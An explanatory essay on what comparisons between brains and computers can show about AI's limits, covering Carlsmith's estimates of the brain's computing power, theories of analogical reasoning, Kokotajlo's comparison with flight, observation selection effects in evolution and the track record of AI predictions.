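# What comparisons with brains and imagined computers can show about the limits of AI

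## The claims at issue and the terms needed to judge them

People who disagree about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) can become often argue from the human brain, since it is the one thing everyone agrees can think at the human level. They count its cells, time its signals or measure its energy use, and compare the result with a computer, sometimes one that nobody has built. These comparisons have led to very different conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill us all, hold that AI on existing hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a human. They explain this figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's website. By contrast, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) calculate in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that a superintelligence (AI that greatly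 exceeds the best people at nearly all cognitive work) would need at least a thousand times the power the United States can generate.

As statements about the chips we have, these cannot both be right. If outdoing even one brain at ordinary speed takes more electricity than a large country produces, nobody is going to run a mind 10,000 times faster on the same chips. (One could reconcile the two by reading the speed figure as a point about how quickly steps of thought could follow one another, with the electricity bill left out. But then it tells us little about what anyone could build.)

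Both arguments also need several separate claims to get from their starting points to their conclusions, and evidence for one claim may give no support to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares start with the switching speed of transistors and end with a decisive advantage over humanity, while Stiefel and Coggan start with the power consumption of a brain simulation and conclude that an AI takeover is highly unlikely any time soon.

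### Five kinds of claim

The most modest claim is that human-level AI is possible at all. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines "human-level" in terms of cognitive tasks, which are specified relationships between inputs and outputs. A machine matches the brain if it can do the tasks the brain does, whether or not it is conscious. The brain is then an existence proof, which shows that this performance is possible but not how hard it is to reproduce. Strong evidence against the claim would require a process in the brain that affects what people can do and that no computer could imitate. Carlsmith assumes there is none and notes that most scientists agree, while citing dissenters from John Lucas in 1961 to Roger Penrose in 1994. A long run of failed attempts to build such a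 machine would be weaker evidence, because the task could be possible but hard enough to take a long time. Stiefel and Coggan think even superintelligence is possible in principle, and they reject the view that only living organisms can show agency.

Saying that a given amount of computing power is *enough* is a bolder claim, because it names a number. Carlsmith explains the logic with the example of a brick bridge. If the only one you know of contains 100,000 bricks, you can be confident that 100,000 are enough to build one. But you know almost nothing about the smallest number that would work, because you have studied one bridge and not the theory of bridges. Similarly, a working system, or a good enough model of the brain, can show that some amount of computation is sufficient. Showing that it is necessary means ruling out every method that uses less, including methods nobody has thought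 of yet. Stiefel and Coggan make a claim about what a superintelligence would *need*, which is much harder to support than a claim about what it could manage with.

Other claims are that ability has a limit. Physics surely limits what a computer of a given size and energy supply can do, but people dispute whether any limit falls near the human level or vastly above it. Someone who thinks it falls near the human level needs either a bound that applies at that level or measurements in which ability stops rising while computing power and data keep growing. The test used for those measurements must leave room for higher scores, since every score flattens as it approaches 100%. A single system that exceeds the supposed limit refutes it, but only for the kind of work in question. For example, a program that beats everyone at chess is little evidence about the limits of AI in running a company.

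Showing that a technology is possible does not show when it will arrive. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel and that gunpowder could not. The research organisation Epoch AI cites this in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) as a case where calculating ahead of the engineers worked, and acknowledges that it chose a success to make the point. The first rocket reached space in 1944, a date nobody could have worked out from Tsiolkovsky's equation. A claim that AI will reach some level by some date needs rates: how fast the inputs grow, how much ability each increase adds, and whether any input is about to run out. For example, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020. Evidence against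 a forecast built on that trend would include a slowdown in the trend, a shortage of chips, power or data, or a poor record for earlier forecasts made by the same method.

Finally, some people claim that the result would be dangerous. Supporting this claim requires evidence about what AI systems would try to do, whether people could notice and stop them, and whether ability would turn into power over the world. On power, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors, who turned fairly small advantages in technology and planning into dominance. The example is relevant, but the conquistadors set out to conquer, and one has to argue separately that an AI would have any similar aim. The danger also depends on how hard it is to build the technologies an AI might use, such as molecular nanotechnology. Epoch AI complains that debaters have hardly considered this, though they have thought hard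 about how good the AIs will be. Kraus (2025) reviews the Yudkowsky and Soares book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and regards the case for doom as still open.

Evidence against danger would include methods of control that keep working as systems become more capable, or obstacles that intelligence alone cannot overcome. An argument that superintelligence is far off provides only limited evidence of this kind, because an AI well short of superintelligence could still do a great deal of harm.

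### Counting computation

Most of the numbers in these arguments are counts of arithmetic operations. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer stores in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures the size of a job, and FLOP/s, the number of FLOP done per second, measures the speed of a machine. Dividing the job's size by the machine's speed gives the time the job takes.

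The distinction matters because training an AI model and running it take very different amounts of computation. In training, a computer runs the model on a huge number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its outputs. Running the model means using it after training. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, a program that recognises what is in a picture. Classifying one image takes it about 10^10 FLOP (a 1 followed by ten zeros), and training it took about 10^19, a billion times more. A V100, a specialised chip that cost around $10,000 in 2020, does about 10^14 FLOP/s. Running constantly at that speed, it could classify 10,000 images a second with the trained model, but would need about 28 hours to train it.

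Training runs have since become far larger. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed the training of xAI's language model Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Carlsmith tentatively concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at its tasks. A computer of that speed would need about 16,000 years to do the computation used to train Grok 4.

Carlsmith's figure also shows why hardware speed alone can't be used to predict when AI will match the brain. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku already ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, hundreds of times the figure. If the estimate is right, a fast enough machine existed then, but no AI could match the brain. As Carlsmith notes, the estimate assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create. Developers now usually create it by training, which is why later forecasters turned from estimating the computation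 needed to run a brain-like system to estimating the computation needed to train one.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so two orders of magnitude are a factor of 100 and three are a factor of 1,000. Growth by a factor of five per year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude per year, and Epoch AI's trend adds up to about four orders of magnitude, or 10,000-fold, since 2020. The unit suits this subject because published estimates for the brain differ by factors of thousands or millions, so an error of a factor of two hardly matters.

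FLOP/s also leaves out memory and communication. A processor that cannot get its data fast enough sits idle, however fast its arithmetic. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation in the 2000s, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths it needed, so he had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. The same problem affects AI hardware today. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index of how well chips run trained models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that measure, while plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Carlsmith deliberately sets such constraints aside and warns readers not to conclude from a FLOP/s figure that any particular computer could do what a brain does.

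### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, and a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions where the neuron meets other neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the next neuron's voltage, making it more or less likely to fire.

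Some synapses affect the receiving neuron more strongly than others. Neuroscientists call this strength the synapse's weight. It changes with the past activity of the two neurons the synapse connects, which is one way the brain learns. Designers of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, borrowed a simplified version of this idea. Their "neurons" pass numbers to one another, and each connection multiplies the number by a weight set during training.

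A typical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. How often neurons fire is less certain. Some can exceed 100 spikes per second, but the average is much lower, partly because spikes use energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Many earlier writers assumed a rate closer to 100, which implies 100 to 1,000 times as much signalling. An estimate of how much work the brain does in a second should use the average, though the maximum may be the right number for an argument about how fast a neuron can fire.

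This textbook outline omits a lot. Neurons also release chemicals that spread to whole groups of cells, some neurons pass current directly to each other, and other brain cells called glia may take part in the processing. Nobody knows how much of this a computer would have to copy. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith was writing in 2020, no one had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

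### What AI systems can do in late 2026

AI systems now contribute to mathematics at the highest level. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found by working with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided Claude for months. By contrast, most of the 377 results that the rival company OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to press coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). AI systems can also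 operate ordinary software. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. But AI systems' abilities are uneven. In November, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its index of general ability, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little sign of models learning from experience when they played one complicated game over and over.

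Some older claims have therefore been tested. In 2020 Carlsmith gave three examples of what a human brain can do: write code for a complex software problem within an hour, review a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week, and earn a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, within six hours. In December 2025 the company Axiom entered its system AxiomProver in that year's Putnam. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the system solved all 12 problems, eight of them before the exam ended. It finished the other four some days later, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. So it met Carlsmith's standard for quality but took longer than six hours. Within a year, AI had helped to settle a problem far harder than any on the Putnam.

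Stiefel and Coggan's position is harder to judge. They wrote in 2023 that no clever code would produce what a human brain produces, because clever algorithms are not robust, flexible or adaptable. AI's results in mathematics are now a large counterexample to the first part of that claim. They anticipated this kind of objection, writing that success in a limited domain does not show intelligence equal to a human's, and the board-game result gives some support to their doubts about adaptability. However, AI now succeeds in much broader domains than it did in 2023.

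## When a comparison with brains counts as evidence

Brains show that human-level thinking is possible, but most people who compare brains with computers also want to say how hard a machine that thinks at that level would be to build, how soon someone will build it, or how far beyond us it could go. They argue by analogy that because brains and computers are alike in some respects, they are probably alike in another. These arguments range from strong to nearly worthless, and their strength has little to do with how vivid they are.

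### What a good analogy needs

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that there might be life on other planets. Like Earth, they orbit the sun and get their light from it, they turn on an axis, and several have moons, so Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they have inhabitants too. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out this argument in a kind of table that Mary Hesse introduced in 1966. One column lists features of the thing we know about (Earth), and the other lists features of the thing we want to know about (Mars, say). Reading across the rows, you see where the two are alike and where they differ. Reading down the Earth column, you see how Earth's features are connected to each other. Reid's argument looks weak here, because the moons of Mars are a reason to expect life there only if moons help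 a planet to support life, and it isn't clear that they do.

Counting similarities cannot replace that step. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in the next one. But nobody knows how to count properties, such as whether "has wings" is one property or fifty, and the person listing them usually has a case to make. As Bartha points out, an advocate will play up the similarities and a critic the differences. An extra similarity can even make an argument worse. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars today is freezing, which makes it more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But freezing makes life harder, so ancient Mars is more likely to have supported it.

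Hesse required three things of a scientific analogy. The two cases must share observable features, those features must be causally connected to the one being inferred, and the cases must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection. Bartha thinks these requirements are broadly right but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory. He correctly guessed that lightning would also share a thirteenth, being attracted by metal points, although he knew of no cause linking it to the other twelve.

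Bartha's account has two tests. An analogy passes the first if you can say what connects the shared features to the inferred one in the familiar case, whether that is a cause, a proof or a strong correlation. It passes the second if you have reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, which means that no known difference would break it. Differences that don't affect the connection don't matter, however many there are. In Bartha's example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. To judge this guess, you check whether the proof for rectangles relies on anything that is missing in three dimensions, rather than counting the ways in which boxes resemble rectangles.

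An analogy that passes both tests may still show only that an idea is worth investigating, not that it is probable. Bartha distinguishes the two, and the difference matters a great deal for arguments about AI, where people often show that something could happen and then talk as if they had shown that it will. Bartha (2020) also agrees with the philosopher John Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal scheme, so one has to look at the facts of each case.

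### Birds and aeroplanes

People who argue about AI often bring up the invention of flight, which is a good worked example because we know how it turned out. Here is the argument an optimist might have made in about 1900, put in Hesse's form.

| | Bird | Proposed aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarities | Heavier than air | Heavier than air |
| | Wings that get lift from moving air | Wings that get lift from moving air |
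| | Muscles that supply power | An engine that supplies power |
| Known differences | Flapping, feathered wings that fold | Rigid wings and a propeller |
| | Lighter than a person | Has to carry a person |
| Inferred similarity | Flies | Can fly |

Air moving past a wing of the right shape pushes it upwards. A bird stays up if this push is at least as great as its weight and its muscles supply enough power to keep it moving. Feathers and folding joints are not essential to this, so their absence from aeroplanes does not weaken the argument.

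The difference in weight is more serious. No living bird that can fly weighs as much as an adult human, and larger flyers need more power for each kilogram they lift. A sceptic who said this in 1900 had a fair point. Watching more birds would not have answered it; that took calculation and experiment. According to the essay *brains planes blimps and algorithms*, the Wright brothers spent a lot of time studying birds, but they also developed simple models of lift, tested them in wind tunnels and built new gliders based on what they found.

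Birds showed that a heavier-than-air object can fly under its own power, so anyone who thought physics ruled this out was mistaken. But they were a poor guide to design. Copying them would have meant building a machine that flapped its wings, and the machines that worked didn't flap. Birds also gave no indication of what an aeroplane would cost to develop or run, or of how fast it could go. Aircraft turned out to be able to fly much faster than the fastest bird, but the fact that birds can fly was not evidence that supersonic flight was possible.

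### Kokotajlo's argument about the brain

People had always been able to watch birds fly, so in 1850 nobody could use birds to work out whether flying machines were fifty years away or five hundred. Predicting the date required knowing what was holding inventors back. In his 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that it was the power of engines relative to their weight. He imagines a late-nineteenth-century optimist who says that flying machines will arrive soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A doubter replies that nobody understands how birds soar for long distances without flapping, or how they steer without crashing. The doubter's claim is true, but Kokotajlo's research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures on historical engines and found that their power-to-weight ratio rose to the level of bird muscle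 at about the time of the first powered flights.

Kokotajlo mainly objects to a common way of arguing that advanced AI is far off. Someone names a property of the brain that seems important to how it works, notes that we don't know how to give it to a machine and that evolution took a very long time to produce it, and concludes that AI that could transform the world is not near. But we would find such properties in the brain whether or not AI was near. Even if a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain would be enough, Kokotajlo writes, "my brain would still look the way it does."

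Evolution could not easily have produced a big, simple brain. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth even harder. A childhood ten times longer, to allow for more learning, would give predators and accidents more chances. Evolution tries out variations on millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so finding clever tricks that save space or learning time takes little extra search. Some of the brain's complexity may also have nothing to do with ability, because an animal needs instincts that make it reproduce as well as the intelligence to survive. Engineers with a large electricity supply face few of these pressures.

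A property of the brain can still count as evidence after this rebuttal, but a sceptic who cites one has to argue that AI needs it and that engineers won't work out how to supply it soon after they have enough computing power. Kokotajlo applies this to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. It isn't enough to say that people learn from far less data than AI does, since birds use energy far more efficiently than aeroplanes and aeroplanes work fine. A better argument would be that the most important jobs, such as running a company or leading an army, provide little data and mistakes in them have serious consequences, and that neural networks would still learn less efficiently than people even if they were several orders of magnitude larger. Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but wasn't convinced by it, partly because some of its claims seemed false.

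Five years later, mathematics is a clear case where AI did not need the property. Language models still learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but a mathematician working with one has proved the Riemann hypothesis. The argument about running companies may still hold, and Epoch AI's finding that models barely improved with practice at a board game slightly supports it.

Kokotajlo also draws a more positive conclusion. If network size and training length play the part that engine power played in flight, human-level AI should follow fairly soon after neural networks match the brain in size and get a human lifetime's worth of training. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the evidence for this is much thinner. It comes from one historical case with incomplete data. Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, and most of the steam-engine figures use the weight of a whole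 locomotive. Kokotajlo reads the graph as showing that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. That could be right, but the graph would look the same if inventors happened to solve the problems of lift and control in the same years that engines became light enough. In that case, better engines alone would not have been enough. Kokotajlo would like someone to study many attempts to build something that already existed in nature, and thinks that if flight proved typical, it would be strong evidence that advanced AI is near.

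### Putting a number on the strength of a comparison

Kokotajlo's complaint about the brain's complexity can be put in terms of a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, you express your probability for the claim as odds and multiply:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were, no matter how striking the evidence is.

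Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that human-level AI requires some ingredient of the brain that nobody will reproduce for decades. Someone then argues that training a huge neural network and hoping for a mind is like shaking a box of gears and hoping for a watch, and supports this by describing how intricate the brain is. If the ingredient is necessary, we would almost certainly find the brain intricate (say 99%), and if it isn't, we would still very probably find it intricate (say 95%), because evolution tends to produce intricate organs. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, so the odds go from 30:70 to about 31:70, and your probability rises from 30% to about 31%.

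Suppose researchers made their networks a hundred times larger and saw no improvement at some everyday task. You might give this result a 60% chance if the ingredient is necessary and a 10% chance if it isn't. The ratio is 6, which raises your probability that the ingredient is necessary from 30% to 72%. This result should change your mind far more than the story of the gears and the watch, even though it is much less vivid.

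The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Anyone who thinks the image of the watch is strong evidence has to say that 95% is too high, and that evolution would quite likely have given us a simple brain if a simple one would do. We can look for biological evidence on whether that is true.

Listing more features of the brain doesn't help much either, because they are not independent pieces of evidence. Once you know that evolution built the brain and have seen one or two intricate features, you expect the rest on either hypothesis. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.04, would raise a probability of 30% to about 39%, but ten intricate features of the brain would raise it by less.

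Strictly speaking, an analogy that cites the brain's intricacy should not change your 30% estimate at all, because you already knew the brain was intricate and should have taken that into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses several ways round this problem. One, which goes back to Wesley Salmon, is to say that analogies help set the starting probability. A good analogy shows that a hypothesis is serious enough to test, and observations then raise or lower its probability. On this view, birds could give someone in 1850 a reason to take flying machines seriously, but only engines and gliders could show how work on them was going.

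### What we can learn from having evolved

There is another way to argue from the brain, which is to look at how it came about. Evolution has no foresight and yet it produced human intelligence, so surely engineers, who do have foresight, can manage it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both argued like this, and Moravec made the comparison with birds, bats and insects explicitly. (Forecasters have also used the amount of computation that evolution did as an input to their estimates.)

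Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument assumes intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and that our existence may not be evidence for this because of an observation selection effect. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who is around to think about the question lives on a planet where it evolved. If we would see the same thing on both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and our existence doesn't help us tell which is true.

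However, not everyone agrees that the ratio is 1. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You wake up and learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers of some relevant kind who actually exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so you should be about 99% sure of heads. Other philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, under which your own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you learn your room number, this makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning the number cancels that advantage, so heads and tails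 end up equally likely.

If you apply the Self-Indication Assumption to evolution, the selection effect does little to weaken the argument from evolution. A universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains vastly more observers like us, so the assumption favours easy evolution by roughly 10^1000 to one. With odds that high, hardly anything we could find in the fossil record would change our minds, and Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. The assumption also makes us certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, provided we initially gave this any nonzero probability. Someone who finds that hard to accept needs evidence about evolution that the selection effect can't explain away.

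Such evidence has to come from things that did not need to happen for us to be here. Echolocation is one example, because humans would be here whether or not bats had evolved it. If you are undecided between echolocation evolving on 1% of planets like ours and it evolving on all of them, finding it on Earth favours the second hypothesis by 100 to 1. For intelligence, the evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system, yet octopuses developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to fetch food from a tube without training. Elephants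 are another case. So the evolution of a fairly clever animal from one with a simple nervous system was probably not extremely unlikely.

This evidence only partly escapes the selection effect, because the lineages still have a lot in common. They all evolved on the same planet and inherited a nervous system, which evolved only once and might have required enormous luck. Their common ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible, much as it had proteins that all animal eyes now use. Octopus intelligence also might not be the kind that could evolve further to the human level. Shulman and Bostrom compare it with chess programs, which beat everyone at chess but cannot easily be adapted to do anything else. No other animal has reached the human level, though this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others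 from following.

The timing of evolution provides some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and you hear only from those who succeed. Some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. Among the successes, all the hard locks take about the same time, because anyone who was slow on one ran out of time. The time left at the end is, on average, about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. So if you know how much time was left, you can estimate how many hard locks there were.

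Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, of which somewhat more than one billion are left. This suggests that the evolution of intelligence involved only a handful of hard steps, meaning steps so unlikely that each would normally take longer than the whole period. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps, only 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But it limits the number of hard steps and not their difficulty, because we could only find ourselves on a planet where every step had happened in time, however unlikely that was.

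Even if we knew that evolution had found intelligence easily, we would still need a reason to think that engineers can do what evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that this reason must come from outside their argument. Much of the evidence now comes from existing AI systems. No selection effect guaranteed that we would see them succeed, because we would still exist if every attempt to build them had failed. Their success doesn't prove that intelligence evolves easily, since language models learn from text that people wrote and so benefit from any luck involved in our evolution. But engineers can use that text, so what they can build now doesn't depend on how likely humans were to evolve.

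### Can people pick analogies to suit themselves?

Flight is a case where copying nature succeeded. Someone who had started from photosynthesis, or from the way skin heals itself, might have been less hopeful. In 2024 Matthew Barnett made a similar complaint about the analogies used to argue that AI is dangerous. He says that people choose these comparisons for the picture they evoke, and that the picture then replaces a model of how AI systems work. One researcher had compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which can be charming when it is small and tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asks why the comparison is with a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee shows that a creature can be friendly when young and dangerous later, but it gives no reason to think that AI will change in the same way. Barnett accepts analogies for explaining an idea, and as examples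 for estimating how often something happens, provided one looks for all the relevant examples and not only the convenient ones.

Critics replied that an analogy may be meant to make one narrow point and should be judged by that point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that fields differ from strings in other ways. On this view, one should ask what a speaker is inferring from comparing AI to a chimpanzee or a retriever and whether it follows, and it makes no sense to ask which animal AI is more like overall.

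They also pointed out that people who are less worried about AI use analogies too. Some compare it to Google Maps, a tool that does what its designers built it to do, and others argue that making AI share our values is much like teaching them to a child. Barnett's account of the future, in which AIs are born into our society and take on roles in it, also reminded one critic of children, though Barnett had labelled it a picture and not an argument. The critic preferred analogies that people make openly, because everyone can see what the speaker is assuming.

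Both sides have a point, and Bartha's tests show how the two points fit together. To defend the chimpanzee comparison as evidence, you would have to say what makes a hand-raised chimpanzee dangerous. Presumably it has drives inherited from wild ancestors, which a kind upbringing doesn't remove. You would then have to give some reason to think that training leaves something similar in an AI. That would give you a small model of how training works, which is what Barnett was asking for, and you would no longer need the chimpanzee. Someone who prefers the retriever comparison would likewise have to show that AI developers' methods select for friendliness as reliably as dog breeders did over thousands of years.

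### Grading predictions about AI

Many comparisons with brains end in a prediction, and Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala have suggested how to grade such predictions. They first separate what someone predicts from how the person arrived at it. The prediction may be a date, a scenario or a claim about what some approach to AI can or cannot achieve. It may be based on a model with explicit assumptions, past cases, philosophical argument or simply the predictor's own judgement. Judgement is trustworthy mainly in fields where experts face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and people who predict when human-level AI will arrive don't get that practice.

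We would therefore expect predicted dates for AI to be poor, and Armstrong and Sotala (2015) found in *How we're predicting AI* that they were. In a collection of 95 predictions, the experts contradicted each other considerably, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed. The collection may also be biased. MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, suspects that people who thought AI was imminent were more likely to make public predictions than people who thought it was distant.

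In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined five well-known cases. These include the 1956 Dartmouth conference, whose organisers hoped for significant progress in a single summer, and Ray Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident, that models do better than expert judgement, and that all predictions should come with more uncertainty.

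Kokotajlo's comparison with flight meets these standards fairly well. Kokotajlo names the quantities that are supposed to matter, so other people can measure them, and calls the evidence weak. The bare assertion that the brain is too mysterious for anyone to match soon meets the standards poorly, because it rests on judgement alone and gives nobody anything to measure. The poor record of expert judgement counts against a confident "not for a century" as much as against a confident "within ten years".

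## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Kokotajlo's comparison with flight requires a figure for the brain that corresponds to the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. One candidate is computing power, which Carlsmith tried to estimate in four ways: adding up the work of the brain's cells, scaling up from a part that computers can already imitate, working out how much computation the brain's energy supply would allow, and comparing communication within a brain to communication within a computer. The estimates range from about 10^12 to nearly 10^22 FLOP/s.

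The cost of the hardware depends heavily on where in this range the truth lies. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s needs ten of the V100 chips of 2020, which cost about $100,000 in total, while one that runs at 10^21 FLOP/s needs ten million, at a cost of $100 billion.

In Carlsmith's bridge example, if you count the bricks in one bridge, you learn how many are enough, but not the fewest that would do. The brain is more like a steel bridge, because as far as anyone knows it doesn't work by doing FLOP. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of each girder, and the total will be enough for a brick bridge. But nobody can say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to without first saying what the two bridges must have in common. So Carlsmith looks for an amount of computation big enough to do the brain's tasks, and doesn't claim that a single number of FLOP/s equals a brain.

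### Adding up the work of the cells

Carlsmith gives the most weight to the "mechanistic" method, which estimates how much computation it would take to imitate the brain's cells well enough to do the brain's tasks. Imitating everything is hopeless. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s. So one has to leave things out, and Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell matters only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns the same incoming signals into the same outgoing ones can then replace the cell, whatever else it omits. The total has three parts:

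total FLOP/s = ordinary signalling between neurons + learning + other kinds of signalling

Most of the ordinary signalling happens at synapses. To find out how busy they are, you multiply their number by the average firing rate:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses per second

The simplest model uses one FLOP for each arrival, which adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. It doesn't need a multiplication, because a spike either arrives or it doesn't. Real synapses are more complicated. For example, the channels that let charged particles into the neuron take time to open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike for this. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as a high figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for other complications:

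10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Some of these inputs are much better established than others. The number of neurons comes from a direct count, with an error of about 10%. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Researchers partly infer the firing rate from how much energy the brain has available for spikes, since recordings tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, over 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings may miss them. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18 FLOP/s.

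The figure of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike is a judgement about how much of what happens at a synapse matters, and nobody has measured it. It accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in the overall range.

The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many researchers who simulate brains instead update every synapse at every time step, often a thousand times a second. At one FLOP per update, this comes to 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith thinks that avoiding the wasted updates is an engineering problem and that the brain's abilities don't depend on them. This seems reasonable, but a choice about how to write the program can then affect the estimate more than any of the biological measurements.

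### How complicated is a neuron?

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. Although the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, this may add significant computation because a program may have to check every neuron at every time step. The amount of computation per check depends on how detailed the model is. Carlsmith compares several models, scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

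| Model of a neuron | FLOP per time step | Time step (milliseconds) | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 | 10^17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10^7 | 1 | 10^21 |
| Detailed model of a neuron's branches and channels | perhaps 10^10 | 1 | perhaps 10^24 |

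The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for how charged particles flow through a neuron's membrane. The version in the table treats the neuron as a single compartment and ignores its branches. Izhikevich argues that his own two-equation model can reproduce the same behaviour with about a hundredth of the computation. Carlsmith guesses that even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is more detailed than necessary, so he keeps 10^17 FLOP/s as the top of the range. Many of the experts Carlsmith interviewed expected simpler models to be adequate, though others were agnostic or took much higher numbers seriously.

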